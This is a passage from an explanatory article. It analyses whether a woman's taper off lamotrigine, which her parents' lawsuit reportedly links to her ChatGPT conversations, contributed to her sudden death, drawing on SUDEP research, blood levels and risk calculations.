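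An unwitnessed death from status epilepticus is also hard to exclude, because the definition of SUDEP rules out only documented cases. In a British study of 612 death records, summarised in *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy*, reviewers thought that nearly half of the 69 deaths attributed to status epilepticus fitted SUDEP better. If Wan had a long seizure alone in her apartment, her death could still have been attributed to SUDEP. The distinction matters little to her parents' argument, since stopping medication can plausibly lead to either.

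Bodies sometimes show signs of a final seizure. Sun and Wang report a bitten tongue, bruises or grazes in 58% of autopsied cases. In a series of 67 deaths they describe, 58 people were at home and 38 were on a bed or couch, most often face down. Wan died at home, but public accounts do not describe her position or any injury to her tongue. A bitten tongue would be good evidence that she had a convulsion shortly before death, but an uninjured one would be only weak evidence against it, because many people who die of SUDEP have no such injury.

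Medical examiners also differ in how they use the term SUDEP. In Maryland, 14 of 15 accepted it as a valid diagnosis, but they gave it as the cause of death in only 7.7% of 104 epilepsy-related autopsies and wrote "seizure", "epilepsy" or something similar in 63.5%. Experts sometimes disagree about how to classify a death as well. *Sudden death in epilepsy*, a review of heart and brain causes, describes a study of more than 1,500 epilepsy-related deaths in which two specialists differed over which cases were definite SUDEP plus and which were only possible SUDEP. The full autopsy report on Wan would therefore be much more informative than the one-line cause of death in the complaint.

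### What the blood level suggests about her last doses

According to the complaint, as reported by EconoTimes, Wan's blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre (µg/mL), below the laboratory's reference range of 3 to 14 µg/mL. The 60 kg person in the earlier worked example averages 8 µg/mL on 400 mg a day, so 0.64 µg/mL is 8% of that person's usual level. The table shows how that person's level could fall that far.

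| Steady daily dose before stopping | Time from stopping until the level falls to 0.64 µg/mL |
|---|---|
| 400 mg | 3.9 days |
| 300 mg | 3.4 days |
| 100 mg | 1.7 days |
| 50 mg | 16 hours |
| 32 mg | None, as this dose gives an average of 0.64 |

The result therefore can't show whether someone tapered gradually or abruptly stopped a full dose four days before death. The level could take anywhere from little more than a day to nearly two weeks to fall from its full-dose value to 0.64, based on the fastest and slowest clearance among the volunteers described earlier.

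Wan's messages narrow the possibilities. She had told ChatGPT that she was reducing the drug, and had reached zero by the evening of February 11. On an even schedule that ended on February 10, the person in the example would have had between 0.1 and 0.3 µg/mL by the time of Wan's last message. The measured level is somewhat higher, possibly because Wan cleared the drug more slowly than average, because she took her last piece of tablet later than scheduled, or because the level rose after death. The difference is too small to show which explanation is correct.

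Wan had asked ChatGPT about resuming the drug, and the result is more useful for checking whether she went back to her old dose. In the example, a single 200 mg tablet would add about 2.6 µg/mL once absorbed, and that amount would take about two days to fall to 0.64 µg/mL. Wan therefore probably did not take a tablet of that size in her last day, unless she died before much of it reached her blood. She could still have taken a small fragment.

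### How the level may have changed after death

Wan's body lay undiscovered for up to about two days. This delay does not explain the low lamotrigine result, because the liver stops removing the drug at death, so the level no longer halves each day. Other processes can still change the level after death.

*Postmortem redistribution of drugs* (Abdelaal, Hegazy and colleagues, 2023) explains that organs such as the liver can hold large amounts of a drug, some of which leaks into nearby blood as cells die and tissues decay. Blood from the heart is close to the liver and lungs, so it can contain much more of the drug than blood from a leg vein. Toxicologists therefore generally prefer a sample from the leg. The public accounts do not specify where in the body Wan's sample came from.

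Researchers can directly measure how much a drug's level changes after death when a hospital happens to have taken blood shortly before the patient died. *Analytical data supporting the “theoretical” postmortem redistribution factor (Ft)* reports 13 such comparisons, covering nine drugs. Levels in blood taken away from the heart were 1.0 to 1.7 times as high after death as before. Lamotrigine was not among the nine drugs, but if its level rose by a factor of 1.7 after Wan died, her level at death was only about 0.4 µg/mL, even lower than the level measured.

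A large fall after death is harder to explain. The blood of the person in the example would have to lose more than nine tenths of its lamotrigine to get from 8 to 0.64 µg/mL. *Drowning of a patient with epilepsy while showering* describes a woman who had only three of her five prescribed antiseizure drugs in her blood. The doctors dismissed the idea that the missing drugs had disappeared after death, because enzymes in the blood do not break them down. They concluded that she had not taken her medication as prescribed. She had also had frequent seizures in her last month. Their reasoning concerns other drugs, so it only indirectly supports reading Wan's level the same way.

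### Drug levels in comparable deaths

The range of 3 to 14 µg/mL makes Wan's result look more unusual than it is. Laboratories base such ranges on living patients, whose doctors usually take blood at a known time after a dose. For *Determination of lamotrigine in human plasma by HPLC-PDA. Application to forensic samples* (2024), Sánchez-Sellero, Álvarez-Freire and colleagues measured lamotrigine in 11 people who had died in Spain. Seven had died of drug poisoning, with levels from 2.46 to 8.99. The other four had lower levels:

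- 0.29 µg/mL in a man of 79 who died in a fall
- 0.95 in a man of 40 who died of natural causes
- 1.22 in a man of 50 who died in a traffic accident
- 1.26 in a woman of 34 who died of natural causes

All four would have been below the range used for Wan. An earlier study, which Sánchez-Sellero and colleagues cite, found post-mortem levels of 0.9 to 7.2 in people who seemed to have been taking lamotrigine as treatment. Wan's level is also below this range, but not far below it.

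These comparisons are limited because Sánchez-Sellero and colleagues do not give the four people's doses. Some may have been prescribed very little lamotrigine or have missed tablets themselves. A level of 0.64 is stronger evidence of missed doses in someone prescribed 400 mg a day than in someone prescribed 50 mg. The best comparison would be an earlier blood test from Wan herself, from when she was reliably taking the full dose.

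A low level would also be stronger evidence about the cause of her death if low levels were more common in SUDEP than in other deaths. Opeskin, Burke and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Comparison of antiepileptic drug levels in sudden unexpected deaths in epilepsy*, which covered 44 people who had died of SUDEP and 44 people with epilepsy who had died of other causes. In each group, 21 people had therapeutic levels. No drug was detectable in 13 of the SUDEP cases and 11 of the others, and the rest had low levels.

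Opeskin and colleagues concluded that their results do not support poor adherence as a risk factor for SUDEP. But the study included so few deaths that the true odds of a low or undetectable drug level could be from about 0.4 to 2.1 times as high in SUDEP as in the other deaths. The comparison group also included people who had died in accidents or by suicide. If they too had often missed their medication, the study would underestimate the importance of missed medication in SUDEP. *Analysis of forensic autopsy cases associated with epilepsy*, a later series of 31 deaths, reported detectable antiseizure drugs in 13 people, with no significant difference between SUDEP and other deaths. None of the 13 had lamotrigine in their blood.

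Hair shows drug use over a longer period than blood because it takes up drugs as it grows. It grows about a centimetre a month, so each centimetre roughly reflects one month of treatment. Williams, Lawthorn and colleagues (2006), in *Variability of antiepileptic medication taking behaviour in sudden unexplained death in epilepsy*, cut hair into one-centimetre segments and measured how much the drug level varied from one to the next, correcting for the gradual loss of drug from older hair. In the table, a higher percentage means the levels varied more.

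| Group | People | Variation in drug level (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| SUDEP | 16 | 20.5% (1.9) |
| Other epilepsy-related deaths | 9 | 15.0% (3.9) |
| Outpatients | 31 | 9.6% (1.4) |
| Hospital inpatients | 38 | 6.2% (2.7) |

Drug levels in hair varied about twice as much in the people who died of SUDEP as in the outpatients, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference between SUDEP and other epilepsy-related deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues concluded that some SUDEP deaths appear preventable. Their study supports a link between unsteady medication and SUDEP, but the cause is less clear. The International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE, 2015) points out in its lecture notes that hair tests cannot distinguish missed tablets from changes a doctor ordered. Doctors change drugs more often for people with uncontrolled seizures, who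 are also more likely to die of SUDEP.

Hair could show how steadily Wan took lamotrigine in the months before her last four weeks, but it would add little about those weeks, because less than a centimetre would have grown and some of that would still have been beneath the scalp. Her father knew she had sometimes changed her medication on her own, according to The New York Times. If she had already been skipping doses in 2025, the taper would have reduced her actual intake by less than the prescribed amount.

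### Arguments for and against the taper as a cause

The timing of Wan's death supports her parents' allegation. She died around four weeks after the alleged taper began and probably within days of her last dose, when she had the least protection. If the taper had made no difference, a death during those weeks would have been as likely early as late. But one death can't establish a pattern, and the low drug level isn't independent of the timing, because both result from her having stopped lamotrigine.

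Her symptoms are more independent evidence, because they suggest that the dose reductions were affecting her brain before she died. Her memory gaps, trouble with words and unusually long silence on the phone make it more likely that the reductions had worsened her epilepsy, which could have caused a fatal convulsion.

Nobody recorded a convulsion in Wan's last weeks, and her symptoms resembled the focal seizures she was already having on the full dose of lamotrigine. A diary of her seizures from late 2025 would help show whether they had become worse.

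Wan was already at risk of SUDEP before January 2026 because she had active epilepsy and lived alone. The taper may still have contributed. Withdrawal is dangerous largely because it worsens an existing tendency to have seizures, so her existing risk and the taper could both have been necessary for her death.

Stress and lack of sleep can also provoke seizures. Wan was facing a deadline for her job and immigration status, and in 2025 her conversations with ChatGPT sometimes lasted for hours, late into the night. If poor sleep did trigger a final seizure, the lack of lamotrigine could still have allowed it to spread.

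The timing of Wan's death could also be a coincidence. Many people use ChatGPT, some of them have epilepsy, and a few will die of SUDEP soon after asking about medication, whatever the answer. Lawyers and journalists hear about these deaths but seldom about people who stop a drug and survive, so one such case is weak evidence of a general danger. Judging whether coincidence explains Wan's death requires comparing the risk during a taper with the risk in the same weeks without one.

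### What a higher risk would imply about one death

*SUDEP in brief*, a set of German recommendations for doctors, gives a SUDEP rate of about 1 per 1,000 person-years in adults and cites rates of around 7 in people whose epilepsy is hard to treat. The higher figure is above most recent estimates for patients like Wan, so it gives a cautious upper starting point. Over four weeks, it becomes:

risk = 7 ÷ 1,000 × 28 ÷ 365 = 0.00054, or about one in 1,900

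The table shows what would happen over four weeks if 100,000 people with this risk stopped their medication and stopping multiplied their risk by different amounts. These multipliers are illustrations, not measured effects of stopping lamotrigine.

| Risk multiplied by | SUDEP deaths | Extra deaths from stopping | Extra deaths as a share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 81 | 27 | 33% |
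| 2 | 107 | 54 | 50% |
| 3 | 161 | 107 | 67% |
| 7 | 376 | 322 | 86% |

Even with a sevenfold increase, more than 99.6% of the people would survive the four weeks, but most of those who died would have survived that period if they had kept taking their medication. So it can be very likely that withdrawal contributed to a particular death, even though the chance of dying was small. The proportion of deaths that are extra does not depend on the starting risk, so it would be the same if 1 per 1,000 were the right rate for Wan.

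In a civil case, the person suing generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Based on risk figures alone, that means showing that stopping lamotrigine more than doubled the risk of SUDEP. The sevenfold difference in the pooled drug trials and the threefold difference in American insurance records suggest that such an increase is possible, but neither figure measures the effect of stopping lamotrigine on that risk.

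The table also gives a group average, while the effect on Wan depends heavily on whether she was already having convulsions on the full dose. If the taper led to her first convulsion in years, then given the Swedish figures, the taper very likely contributed to her death. Her neurologist's records of past convulsions and any injuries noted in the autopsy report could therefore be more useful for determining the cause of her death than a more precise measurement of the lamotrigine in her blood.
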